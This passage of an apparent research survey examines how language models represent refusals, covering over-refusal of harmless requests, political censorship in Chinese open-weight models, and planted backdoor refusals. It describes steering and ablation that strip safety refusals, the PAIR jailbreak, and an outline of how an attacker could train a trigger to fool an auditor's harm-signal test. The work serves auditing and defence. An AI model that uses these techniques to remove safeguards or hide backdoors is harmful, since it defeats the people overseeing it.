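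Planted refusals usually reject harmless requests, so accidental refusals of harmless requests are a relevant comparison. Joad and colleagues computed a direction by comparing harmless prompts that a model had wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it had answered. Its cosine with the usual direction was only about 0.10. The new direction was less stable than the usual one, and one version used just 23 wrongly refused prompts. Even so, the result suggests that accidental overrefusals can look quite unlike safety refusals, so a low cosine with the usual direction is poor evidence that somebody planted a refusal.

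### Refusals in models that reason first

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers, and this text becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterwards. A refusal can therefore depend on the chain of thought as well as on the model's activations at the end of the user's message.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused, steered it away from refusal with a direction found by averaging, and varied what happened to the chain of thought.

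| Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Written earlier under steering, then inserted | 48% |

Removing the original reasoning made steering much more effective, so that text was helping to sustain the refusal. Reasoning written under steering led the model to answer almost half the requests without further steering. A planted refusal in a reasoning model might also depend on both the refusal direction and the written reasoning. An auditor who steers only the final answer could underestimate how much a refusal depends on the direction, and should also let the model rewrite its reasoning under steering.

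Yang and colleagues studied only one model and did not test which parts of the reasoning mattered. Their results may also not apply to refusals with blank reasoning, which have no written argument to sustain them. Rager and colleagues often saw such refusals in a larger DeepSeek model, including on Chinese politics.

Yang and colleagues also found that searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" caught only 36% of this model's refusals in a sample of 50 hand-labelled responses. An intervention that only changed the wording of refusals could therefore appear to remove them.

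### How planted refusals compare

Kim and colleagues compared the direction for a planted (backdoor) refusal with the direction for safety refusals in the same model. For the backdoor direction, they averaged activations over the model's replies to triggered prompts and subtracted the average over its replies to ordinary prompts. For the safety direction, they compared refusals of harmful prompts with compliant replies to harmful prompts. Because both sets of prompts were harmful, harmfulness should have influenced the result less than in the original procedure.

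For the targeted-refusal backdoor, the cosine between the two directions was 0.51 in a Gemma model and 0.66 in a Qwen model. The overlap with a space of four refusal directions was higher, at 0.62 and 0.86. Backdoors that changed the sentiment of a reply or inserted malicious code overlapped far less with the single refusal direction.

These figures are similar to the cosines between different kinds of legitimate refusal, so distance from the safety direction does not distinguish a planted refusal from a legitimate one. The figures may also be inflated, because Kim and colleagues averaged activations over the tokens of the reply, where the model is writing an apology in both cases. Some of the similarity could therefore come from the wording of the refusal rather than its cause. Measuring just before the reply begins, as Arditi and colleagues did, would reduce this problem.

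The part of a direction that lies outside the refusal space may be more useful to an auditor. If a direction of length one has an overlap of 0.86 with the refusal space, the component outside that space has length √(1 − 0.86²), or about 0.51. For the Gemma model it is about 0.78. Kim and colleagues use this component to remove a backdoor while leaving safety refusals alone. They found that deleting a whole backdoor direction could weaken the model's safety, even when the backdoor affected sentiment. The component could contain information about the trigger, but it could equally reflect the planted sentence's unusual wording or the difference between an everyday request and a harmful one.

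Mahmoud and colleagues likewise found that refusal backdoors are harder to suppress than other backdoors, and suggest this is probably because they overlap with legitimate safety mechanisms.

Some refusals of harmless requests may overlap much less. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, told two small models to refuse everything, then asked harmless questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. One direction was enough to control the models' safety refusals, but ablating it, or up to five directions found in the same way, did little to stop the instructed refusals. The researchers also could not reliably control the instructed refusals with five directions derived from refusals of harmless questions. This second result is weaker evidence of a different mechanism, because they took the activations for those five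 directions at the end of a finished reply and the activations for the safety directions before any reply began.

Wang and colleagues show that a model can refuse in the usual words while depending very little on the safety direction. Their results do not show how a planted refusal would behave, because they used an instruction in the prompt rather than a backdoor in the weights. Refusals therefore share one mechanism only in a loose sense. Many kinds of refusal have a component in common, and adjusting it makes a model more or less likely to refuse. But that component does not have to be a single vector, and some refusals depend on other components.

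This limits what an auditor can learn by ablating the safety direction during a suspicious refusal. If the model then answers, the refusal depended on a mechanism that safety refusals also use, but it could still have come from planted training, a company policy or an accident of training. If the model still refuses, the cause might be a backdoor, missing information in the request, a system prompt, the model's written reasoning or a direction measured at the wrong layer. To narrow these down, the auditor needs to know what the model represents about the request besides that it is about to refuse, starting with whether it treats the request as harmful.

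## Finding the reason for a refusal in the activations

A strong signal along the refusal direction shows that a model is about to refuse, but not why. When a model refuses to help with a poisoning, something in its activations presumably marks the request as harmful. In the planted refusal, the weather sentence is harmless and the model's French is good enough to translate it. If activations contain evidence of the reason for a legitimate refusal, the lack of such evidence might reveal a planted one.

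### Reading harmfulness separately from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of harmfulness that does not depend on whether the model refuses. When they removed the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that the refusal often forms at those tokens.

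They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's message with activations at the last formatting token. At each position they found two clusters, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the requests that the model had handled wrongly.

| Request | Closer cluster at the last token of the message | Closer cluster at the last formatting token |
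|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations at the end of the message group requests by harmfulness, while those at the end of the formatting that follows group them by whether the model will refuse. Of the neighbouring tokens Zhao and colleagues checked, only the last token of the message grouped requests by harmfulness in every model.

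Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful requests at that token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the refusals alone do not show that the two directions do different things.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues used a task that reverses the usual answers. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, and asked it to reply "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's normal reply of "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it unchanged. When the user wanted to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No".

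The change from "No" to "Certainly" is good evidence that the direction does more than encourage refusal, because a direction that only encouraged refusal would have favoured "No". The unchanged "No" is much weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect the model's assessment of harm, because "No" is also a refusal word. Adding the refusal direction in the bomb example also produced "No". In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao said that without the forced choice the results would be mixed, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining to answer.

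A harm signal could also be little more than a reaction to alarming words. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this with harmful and harmless prompts matched for wording, using Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention. A classifier given only surface features reached an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. Probes on two internal components reached 0.95 and 0.99, so at least in this model, the harm signal reflects more than vocabulary.

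The layer matters as well as the token. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and compared them at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between them peaked around layer 12 and fell in layers 20 to 28, and by layer 27 they were nearly at right angles. An auditor who measured harmfulness at layer 12 of this model would largely be measuring refusal. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the cosine had no such peak in the middle layers. It stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network and rose sharply at layer 28.

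Chua and colleagues also compared five model families and found the cleanest separation at the prompt in Llama and Gemma. They list Qwen among the more entangled models, which is hard to reconcile with its low cosines. Both directions come from the same prompts and differ only in token position, so the low cosines may partly reflect the difference between a word and a formatting token. The reversed-answer task is better evidence that harmfulness and refusal are distinct inside the model.

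### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also refuse when they cannot know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, by Son, Kim and colleagues, compares these refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four matched requests. In a set, one request might be for the phone number of an invented person, which the model cannot know, and another for the number of a real private individual, which it should not give out. The other two requests are controls, each changing only the target of one of the first two so that the model can answer.

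The sets cover 20 topics, from forged documents to medical advice. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in its original form and in a version they further trained to make both kinds of refusal. They kept a set only if all six models refused both requests that called for refusal and answered both controls. This filter removed 56 of the last 269 candidates. The results therefore describe clear-cut refusals, and borderline ones may look different.

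For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the activations for the controls from those for the refused requests, at the last token of the prompt. The cosine between the two resulting directions peaked between a quarter and halfway through the layers, at 0.70 to 0.79 depending on the model. The paper also reports that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a shared direction and a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. These figures add nothing to the cosine. The shared direction is the line halfway between the two, so for a cosine c

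shared component = √((1 + c)/2), remainder = √((1 − c)/2)

and cosines of 0.70 and 0.79 give exactly the reported ranges. Two completely unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0, would still have a "shared" component of 0.71.

Son and colleagues also tried to rule out shared wording as the only reason the two refusals look alike. They reasoned that if wording were the explanation, the two controls should be at least as similar to each other as the two refused requests. The controls were more similar in every model (0.938 against 0.898 in the original Llama, for example), so the check does not rule out shared wording. Subtracting the controls is a better safeguard because it removes most of what the requests have in common.

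The researchers then trained a probe to separate one kind of refusal from its controls and tested it on the other kind.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | Knowledge refusals | 0.95–0.96 |
| Safety refusals | Safety refusals | 0.82–0.86 |
| Safety refusals | Knowledge refusals | 0.80–0.86 |
| Knowledge refusals | Safety refusals | 0.58–0.63 |

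A probe trained on safety refusals works about as well on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals does only a little better than guessing on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. A simpler reading is that the knowledge probe learned to detect invented names, which would explain both its high accuracy on its own task and its low accuracy on requests about real people.

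Son and colleagues also found that the difference between knowledge refusals and safety refusals was close to zero through most of the network's layers and grew sharply in the last few. Translated into vocabulary, the direction shared by both kinds favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions linked "presently" and "based" with knowledge refusals, and "illegal" and "privacy" with safety refusals. Adding the knowledge part made a model's refusal cite missing information, and adding the safety part made it cite safety. They call this pattern *commit-then-specify* because the model first commits to refusing, through a mechanism common to both kinds, and then specifies the grounds.

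Some of this late separation comes from how the researchers measured it. They took the reference from the final layer, and because the two remainders are always exact opposites, the two refusals have to point in opposite directions there. The timing of the separation does come from the data, and the separation still appeared late when the researchers took the reference from other layers. However, activations usually grow larger towards the end of a network, and the calculation did not correct for size.

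If commit-then-specify is right, auditors will have trouble finding the reason for a refusal, because a signal that appears after the model has committed to refusing may shape the explanation without having caused the refusal. A planted refusal that imitates a safety apology could come with a late safety signal only because the model is preparing to write the apology. The planted sentence in Li and colleagues' benchmark attributes the refusal to a lack of capability, so it might come with something like a knowledge signal instead.

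The reason for a refusal is also much harder to detect in the activations than the refusal itself. A probe trained to detect refusals of either kind beat a version trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45 in AUROC, close to the largest possible gain. A probe trained to tell the two kinds apart beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11.

### Tracing a refusal back to earlier features

To find causes, an auditor can start from the refusal direction and work backwards. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study of Google's small model Gemma-2-2b-it, does this with gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity would alter another. The method has four steps:

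1. Measure the refusal signal m, the component of the last token's activation along the refusal direction at layer 15.
2. Compute the gradient of m with respect to the activation at each prompt token in layer 5.
3. Compare this gradient with the direction dᵢ of each SAE feature in layer 5, and add up the results over all tokens t. This gives the feature's sensitivity, sᵢ = Σₜ (∂m/∂hₜ) · dᵢ.
4. Add the features with the highest sensitivity to the activations, one at a time, and see whether the model refuses.

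One prompt asked for a strategy for hugging someone, which the model normally provides. Adding the feature with the highest sensitivity, which responds to sexual content, made the model refuse and say that sexually explicit content went against its guidelines. The features that pushed hardest against refusal concerned social gestures, farewells and greetings. Adding an infectious-disease feature to a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium produced a refusal that mentioned a dangerous pathogen. Adding a scam feature to a question about getting paid by a client made the model decline to explain how to scam people.

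These features could cause a refusal, but the study does not show that they explain any refusal the model makes on its own. The model answered all three prompts, and a feature can have high sensitivity without being active. To explain a refusal, the auditor would multiply each feature's sensitivity by its activation, a variant from earlier work that the study mentions. A feature with a sensitivity of 2 and an activation of 0 would contribute nothing, whereas one with a sensitivity of 0.5 and an activation of 6 would contribute about 3.

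The method may also work poorly on prompts that the model already refuses, which matter most to an auditor. The researchers expect the refusal signal to be saturated on these prompts, so that small changes barely affect it and the gradient is weak. One way around this would be to take gradients at several points between the activations for the refused prompt and those for a similar prompt that the model answers. The study is also limited because the researchers wrote its three prompts by hand to sit close to the border of refusal, and chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

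### The missing-reason test

Together these methods suggest a test. The auditor takes a refusal that persists without any system prompt or filter and computes four scores: R for refusal, H for harm, P for a conflict with policy and K for missing knowledge. The refusal is suspicious if

R > t_R, while H < t_H, P < t_P and K < t_K

where each t is a threshold set on requests whose reasons the auditor already knows. R comes from the last formatting token. H comes from the last token of the message, at a layer where harmfulness and refusal are well separated. K could come from matched requests like those of Son and colleagues. P has no good instrument. The safety end of their contrast includes law and privacy, but none of these studies offers a direction for an organisation's policy in general.

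If the planted trigger acts directly on the refusal mechanism, the weather sentence should have a high R and low scores on everything else. Attribution might then identify the trigger phrase. But many legitimate or accidental refusals will probably have the same scores.

Accidental refusals of harmless requests are the most common problem. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the activations for these requests resemble those for harmless requests at the end of the message and those for refused requests at the end of the formatting, so the test would flag them. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. One of their prompts, like the weather sentence, asks for a translation, in this case into French, of a question about making chlorine gas. The wrongly refused prompts clustered with answered prompts for the same task, such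 as translation, instead of forming a separate group. On a scale from −1 to 1, clustering scored 0.45 by task but only 0.17 by whether the model refused.

In the same model, the direction for accidental refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. A probe separated the two kinds of refusal perfectly from the earliest layers, but Maskey and colleagues warn that it may only have picked up differences in wording. An auditor who trained a probe on planted and accidental refusals would have to rule out the same explanation.

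Attribution could show that some accidental refusals were not planted by tracing them to an alarming phrase such as "chlorine gas". *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) estimates how strongly individual words push a model towards refusing, which could give the auditor a list of words likely to cause refusals. But the phrase that causes a refusal may be innocuous. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* deletes the openly harmful words from harmful training examples and treats the remaining text as a candidate trigger. If the request is for a step-by-step guide to building a bomb, the remaining text would include "step-by-step guide". In the activations, harmless requests that the models refused lay closer to such remaining text than requests they answered did. A model that refuses because of a stock phrase from its safety training looks very much like a model with a planted phrase trigger.

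The test also gives the wrong result on disguised harmful requests. Chua and colleagues examined PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites a harmful request in innocent-sounding language. The rewritten prompts scored lower on harmfulness than ordinary harmless prompts, even though they still activated the refusal direction. Refusing such a request is correct, but the harm signal that would justify the refusal is missing. A possible remedy is to ablate the refusal direction, let the model answer, and measure harmfulness in the answer. Chua and colleagues found that the signal returned there.

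A probe can also fail on unusual inputs without the auditor noticing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested a probe on prompts written in various encodings. The probe appeared to work on 14 of them according to a standard statistical test, but only two of those results held up in a comparison with text that no model could have decoded. The paper also withdrew an attempt to use a probe to test whether encoding weakens a model's representation of harm or only the model's use of that representation. A low harm score on a prompt containing a strange trigger string deserves similar caution.

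### Restrictions that a company wanted

Many sanctioned refusals have nothing to do with harm or ignorance. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests assistants limited to one subject, such as a children's nutrition assistant that is asked about diagnosing diabetes in adults. The question is harmless and the underlying model probably knows the answer, but the operator wants the assistant to decline. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) likewise generates business policies that specify which kinds of information a chatbot discusses or refuses to discuss.

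Removing the system prompt would lift a restriction written there, even one as extreme as the example in *COSMIC* (2025), where a model answers "I can't fulfill that request" when asked for the three primary colours. A restriction trained into the weights may produce the same four scores as a planted refusal on the same subject. A better instrument for P might detect that the model is applying a learned rule, but that would not distinguish the two, because an attacker's rule is also learned.

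### Triggers that raise the harm signal

A planted refusal can also pass the test if the model represents the prompt as harmful. The simplest way for an attacker to arrange this is to choose a trigger that already sounds dangerous, such as a topic close to weapons or drugs. Training could also produce this representation by accident. Adding the harmfulness direction to a model's activations makes it refuse, so a model trained to refuse at "BadMagic" might learn to represent any sentence containing that word as harmful.

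Triggers can change how a model represents harm. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests, and found that the trigger moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. A planted refusal would need the opposite shift, which the study did not test.

An attacker who knew about the test could train for this shift directly. Chua and colleagues developed their method to make models safer, and it includes a penalty that applies whenever a harmful prompt produces too weak a signal along either direction:

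L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosines of the activations with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the minimum that training aims for. Applying the same penalty to harmless prompts that contain a trigger would teach the model to represent them as harmful. Nobody appears to have tried this, but the necessary components are public.

The auditor could have a person judge each request independently and flag any mismatch with the model's harm signal, such as a strong signal on a sentence about the weather. This would catch the crude version of the attack, but it would also flag every ordinary error in which the model mistook a harmless request for a harmful one. It would not help much when the trigger topic is close to a dangerous one.

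A less careful attacker might not alter the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues found that it stayed largely unchanged after training that made models accept harmful requests. However, that training removed refusals, and planting them could affect the signal differently.

### Evidence from planted refusals

No published study appears to have run the missing-reason test on planted refusals. The closest evidence is from Kim and colleagues, who plotted later-layer activations of a Gemma model with a planted refusal. Triggered prompts had as large a component in the refusal space as harmful prompts did, but the two groups separated along the backdoor direction. Planted and safety refusals can therefore share the same refusal signal and still differ internally.

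Kim and colleagues' result does not show that planted refusals differ from safety refusals by lacking a reason. They did not measure harmfulness separately, and they compared planted refusals only with refusals of harmful requests, which are the easiest to tell apart from a refused translation. A proper trial would measure the harm signal at the end of the message for three kinds of prompts: those that trigger the planted refusal, harmless ones that the same model refuses by accident, and those that trigger a harmless restriction trained in the same way but with the developer's approval.

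## Political refusals in Chinese open-weight models as a test case

Some existing models contain refusals that have little to do with harm or ignorance. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish models that refuse harmful requests and also refuse or evade questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Few people outside China would call a question about those protests harmful, and the models often contain the information needed to answer it. In this respect, the political refusals resemble planted refusals on a topic.

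The political refusals also come from commercial training, whereas behaviour that researchers implant for a test can be narrowly localised and too easy to detect, as Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often gave false answers on censored subjects but sometimes gave correct ones. When they trained the smaller model on general honesty data, the share of reference facts it revealed over ten tries rose from 26% to 73%. The training data had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

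Chinese open-weight models have no known attacker. Ko (2026) notes in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* that Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values", so the developers probably intended many of the refusals, regardless of whether state-required restrictions should count as sanctioned. Cyberey and Evans (2025) observe in *Steering the CensorShip* that the same restriction can be safety to one person and censorship to another. Studies of these models therefore test whether an auditor can separate refusals by topic, not detect an attack.

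Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to make that separation in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* by erasing the concept of politics from a model's activations. On 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63% to 15%, which suggests that the political content caused most of the refusals. But the rate excludes nonsensical replies, and the same procedure made the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 produce only nonsense, so the erasure may have damaged Llama 3.1 too. All the prompts were political, so the drop doesn't show whether Llama 3.1 would still have refused other harmful requests.

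### Refusals that skip the reasoning

Cyberey and Evans started with ordinary safety refusals. Where Arditi and colleagues sorted prompts into harmful and harmless, they scored each prompt by how the model responded:

refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) · f(s)

Here s is a possible opening of the reply to prompt x, and p(s | x) is its probability. The value f(s) is 1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if a search for stock phrases is inconclusive. The *refusal–compliance vector* is the usual difference between averages, with more weight given to clear-cut cases.

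Steering with this vector worked on eight open models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the average probability of refusal from 0.91 to 0.06 on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Steering the other way raised the probability from 0.01 to 1.00 on everyday instructions. Scoring prompts by the model's response is an improvement, but the prompts came from one harmful and one harmless collection, so harm and refusal are still mixed together.

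Cyberey and Evans then examined three reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen 2.5 models on the output of its larger model R1. They gave the models 513 harmful prompts and 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable. The table shows how often the models refused and what share of those refusals had blank reasoning, calculated from the published rates.

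| Model size | Harmful prompts refused | Share of these refusals with blank reasoning | Political prompts refused | Share of these refusals with blank reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7% | 15% | 25% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 23% | 19% | 32% | 97% |
| 32 billion | 26% | 10% | 44% | 95% |

The models usually reasoned before refusing a harmful request and almost never before refusing a political one. Cyberey and Evans call this missing reasoning "thought suppression". The 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning on 75% of the political prompts, and in more than half of those cases it answered rather than refused, often with a response close to the government's position.

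They also found a vector for thought suppression. Right after the marker that opens the reasoning, the model writes either an empty line, which ends the reasoning immediately, or an ordinary line break. They used the difference between the two probabilities as each prompt's suppression score, which replaced the refusal score in the calculation. When they steered the 7-billion-parameter model away from suppression, it reasoned as usual and could explain why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China.

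Blank reasoning separates political from safety refusals more clearly than anything else in these studies, but an auditor can see it without inspecting activations. It may also be a side effect of how DeepSeek formatted its training data. If the political examples gave a short reply with no reasoning, the models would have learned to skip the reasoning on those topics. An attacker who trained a reasoning model on refusals in this format could produce the same pattern, and so could a company adding a restriction it openly acknowledges.

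### Removing political refusals and keeping the others

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tried to remove only the political refusals from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model with 80 billion parameters. They could not find these refusals by searching for stock phrases, because the model often responded to sensitive questions with official talking points instead of an apology. They therefore had another language model judge five answers to each prompt, scoring refusals as 1 and real answers as −1. Deflections and government-aligned answers counted as refusals. The prompt's refusal score is the average of the five scores, with more probable answers given more weight.

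They also changed how to calculate the direction. A plain difference between averages can point along a coordinate that varies a great deal for unrelated reasons. Their *ridge-regularised* direction corrects for this:

v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_refused − μ_answered)

The μ's are the average activations for refused and answered prompts, and the matrix Σ measures how much activations vary among answered prompts. I is the identity matrix, and λ, set to 0.01, keeps the calculation stable.

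Suppose the two averages differ by 2 on each of two coordinates, and the variance among answered prompts is 1 on the first coordinate and 9 on the second. The plain difference is (2, 2). The corrected difference is (2/1.01, 2/9.01), or about (1.98, 0.22), which points almost entirely along the first coordinate, which varies less. The version that worked best also weights prompts by their refusal scores and measures activations relative to the average for neutral prompts.

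The table shows the share of prompts each model refused before and after steering. There were 340 political prompts, and the harmful prompts came from JailbreakBench. "Broad" training data added mathematics, code and ordinary conversation to the prompts about China.

| Model | Direction and training data | Political prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | Weighted ridge, broad | 92.4% → 23.8% | 99% → 99% |
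| 80 billion | Weighted difference, broad | 92.4% → 33.7% | 99% → 84% |
| 80 billion | Plain difference, China only | 92.4% → 33.2% | 99% → 81% |
| 4 billion, reasoning | Weighted ridge, broad | 81.5% → 34.7% | 98% → 78% |
| 4 billion, no reasoning | Weighted ridge, broad | 89.1% → 32.7% | 99% → 55% |

The top row shows that steering can remove most of a model's political refusals and leave its safety refusals intact. That row reports the best of eight combinations of method and data that the researchers tried on this model. The other seven left the refusal rate on harmful prompts between 81% and 92%. The successful combination also lowered the model's score on a set of engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%.

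Selective removal does not by itself prove that the two kinds of refusal use different mechanisms, because harmful prompts might just produce a stronger refusal signal. If a model refused whenever the signal exceeded 4, and political prompts scored 5 and harmful ones 9, subtracting 2 would stop only the political refusals. But if only signal strength mattered, removing more political refusals should also remove more safety refusals. The weighted ridge direction removed more political refusals than the plain difference did, without removing any safety refusals, so the choice of direction matters as well as how strongly it is applied.

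García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while the small ones merge them. This is plausible, but the large model also lost safety refusals when steered along most of the directions they tried. The steering settings also differed, since they steered the large model weakly across 16 layers and the small ones more strongly at two or four layers.

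They also steered the large model towards refusing. On questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing, refusals rose from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on everyday prompts. When they steered hard enough for the model to refuse every political question, it also refused most everyday prompts. The direction therefore seems to combine a general push towards refusal with something specific to politics.

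### Nearly perpendicular directions

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) measured the angle between political and safety directions in five models. He calculated the political direction by subtracting the average activations for 24 neutral prompts from those for 24 matched questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and the safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

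| Model | Developer | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek | −0.03 to 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 01.AI | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 0.93 in early layers, falling to −0.07 |

Frank gives 0.07 as the largest cosine in the first four models, overlooking the −0.14 in Yi's early layers, which also corresponds to nearly a right angle. The strong overlap in GLM depended on the prompts. When he used 24 broader political questions, the cosine at the same layer fell from 0.93 to 0.16. The number of prompts also mattered, since Yi's cosine had been 0.83 with only eight safety pairs.

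Frank grouped the prompts by subject, not by whether the model refused them, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that most models handle political and safety refusals separately. The grouping makes little difference to the safety direction if the models refuse most harmful prompts, but it matters a great deal for the political direction because the models answer most political prompts. Yi refused none of them in English. Frank's *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B refused only nine prompts in a larger set of 120, eight of them about Tiananmen. His political direction therefore comes mostly from comparing questions about China that a model answers with questions about other places that it also answers.

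Adding a third coordinate, for politics, to the earlier example with refusal and harm coordinates shows the effect. The safety direction (5, 4) becomes (5, 4, 0). Political prompts have a politics coordinate of 4 whether or not the model refuses them, and a refusal coordinate of 5 if it does.

| Share of political prompts refused | Average position | Cosine with the safety direction |
|---|---|---|
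| All | (5, 0, 4) | 0.61 |
| One in three | (1.67, 0, 4) | 0.30 |
| None | (0, 0, 4) | 0 |

The cosine ranges from 0.61 to 0 even though political and safety refusals use the same refusal coordinate throughout. In one of Frank's smaller tests, Qwen3-8B refused about one in three political prompts. At that rate, the cosine would be 0.06 if the politics coordinate were 20 instead of 4, which matches the highest value he measured in Qwen3-8B. Nearly perpendicular directions may therefore show only that politics and harm are different subjects.

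Son et al. and Kim et al. found higher cosines between other kinds of refusal, roughly 0.5 to 0.8, which supports this explanation. Both teams compared prompts the model refused with prompts it answered. Shared wording may have raised some of those figures, but Frank's method would probably have given a low cosine even if political and safety refusals used the same mechanism. His results are therefore not good evidence that political refusals are more separate from safety refusals than planted ones are.

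### What happens when the directions are removed

Removing a direction is a more direct test, because it can show whether the refusals depend on it. Frank did this in four models, using the formula

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary ablation, which removes the component. In Qwen3-8B, however, he used values from 2 to 20. The refusals disappeared at α = 8, which reverses the component and makes it seven times as large, so the intervention did more than remove it.

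He reports that removing the political direction from GLM, DeepSeek and Phi ended their censorship and produced accurate answers. The human-coded results are much weaker. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. Removing the safety direction gave 14 accurate answers and five evasive ones. These differences are too small to show which direction the censorship depended on.

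With its political direction removed, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but gave false accounts of history, such as describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Of 96 responses, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 14% were entirely off topic, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's political direction also encodes facts about the events. The strength of the intervention may have contributed, but removing the safety direction from the same model produced no wrong events, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

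With the safety direction removed, Qwen3-8B still refused in 35% of responses and was evasive in another 23%. Frank writes that this intervention "removes political censorship", but his figures show a partial effect at most. He suggests that political and safety refusals may interact even though their directions are perpendicular.

The political direction also depended heavily on the topic. A direction Frank derived from Tiananmen prompts cut refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero, while one derived from eight subjects only lowered Qwen3-8B's overall refusal rate from 23.6% to about 18.4%. He repeated the Tiananmen experiment with separate prompts for choosing and testing α, but the model already answered all the test prompts, so there were no refusals to remove.

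Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, offers better evidence of a shared mechanism. Hobbyists publish "abliterated" models, whose weights they have edited to remove the general refusal direction. They usually derive this direction from harmful and harmless requests. In an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, every refusal to discuss the events of 1989 disappeared. Ko checked which weights had changed but not how the editor had calculated the new values, so political prompts could have influenced the edit. Casademunt and colleagues expected a similar result for questions that a model always refuses, but they built their benchmark mainly from questions that the models sometimes answer.

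Ko's result and the loss of safety refusals in the 4-billion-parameter models both suggest that political and safety refusals share some internal mechanisms. The 80-billion-parameter model shows that steering can sometimes affect one kind without the other. Most likely, both kinds depend on a common refusal component but are triggered by different representations of the request, which are easier to separate in some models than in others.

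To test this properly, researchers would need to compare refused and answered prompts on the same subject. For the political direction, they could use Liu and colleagues' matched requests, set in China and abroad, and correct for the country's name. For the safety direction, they would compare harmful requests that the same model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. They would then remove each direction in turn and count the political and safety refusals.

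*How Alignment Routes* traces refusals through individual attention heads, the units that move information between token positions. It examines political refusals in Qwen and safety refusals in Phi and Gemma, so it cannot show whether a single model uses the same heads for both.

### When approved answers replace refusals

Auditors may find fewer political refusals to examine in newer models. Frank gave four Qwen models 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese and had Google's Gemini rate the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party talking points).

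| Model | Release | Refused | Average rating of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

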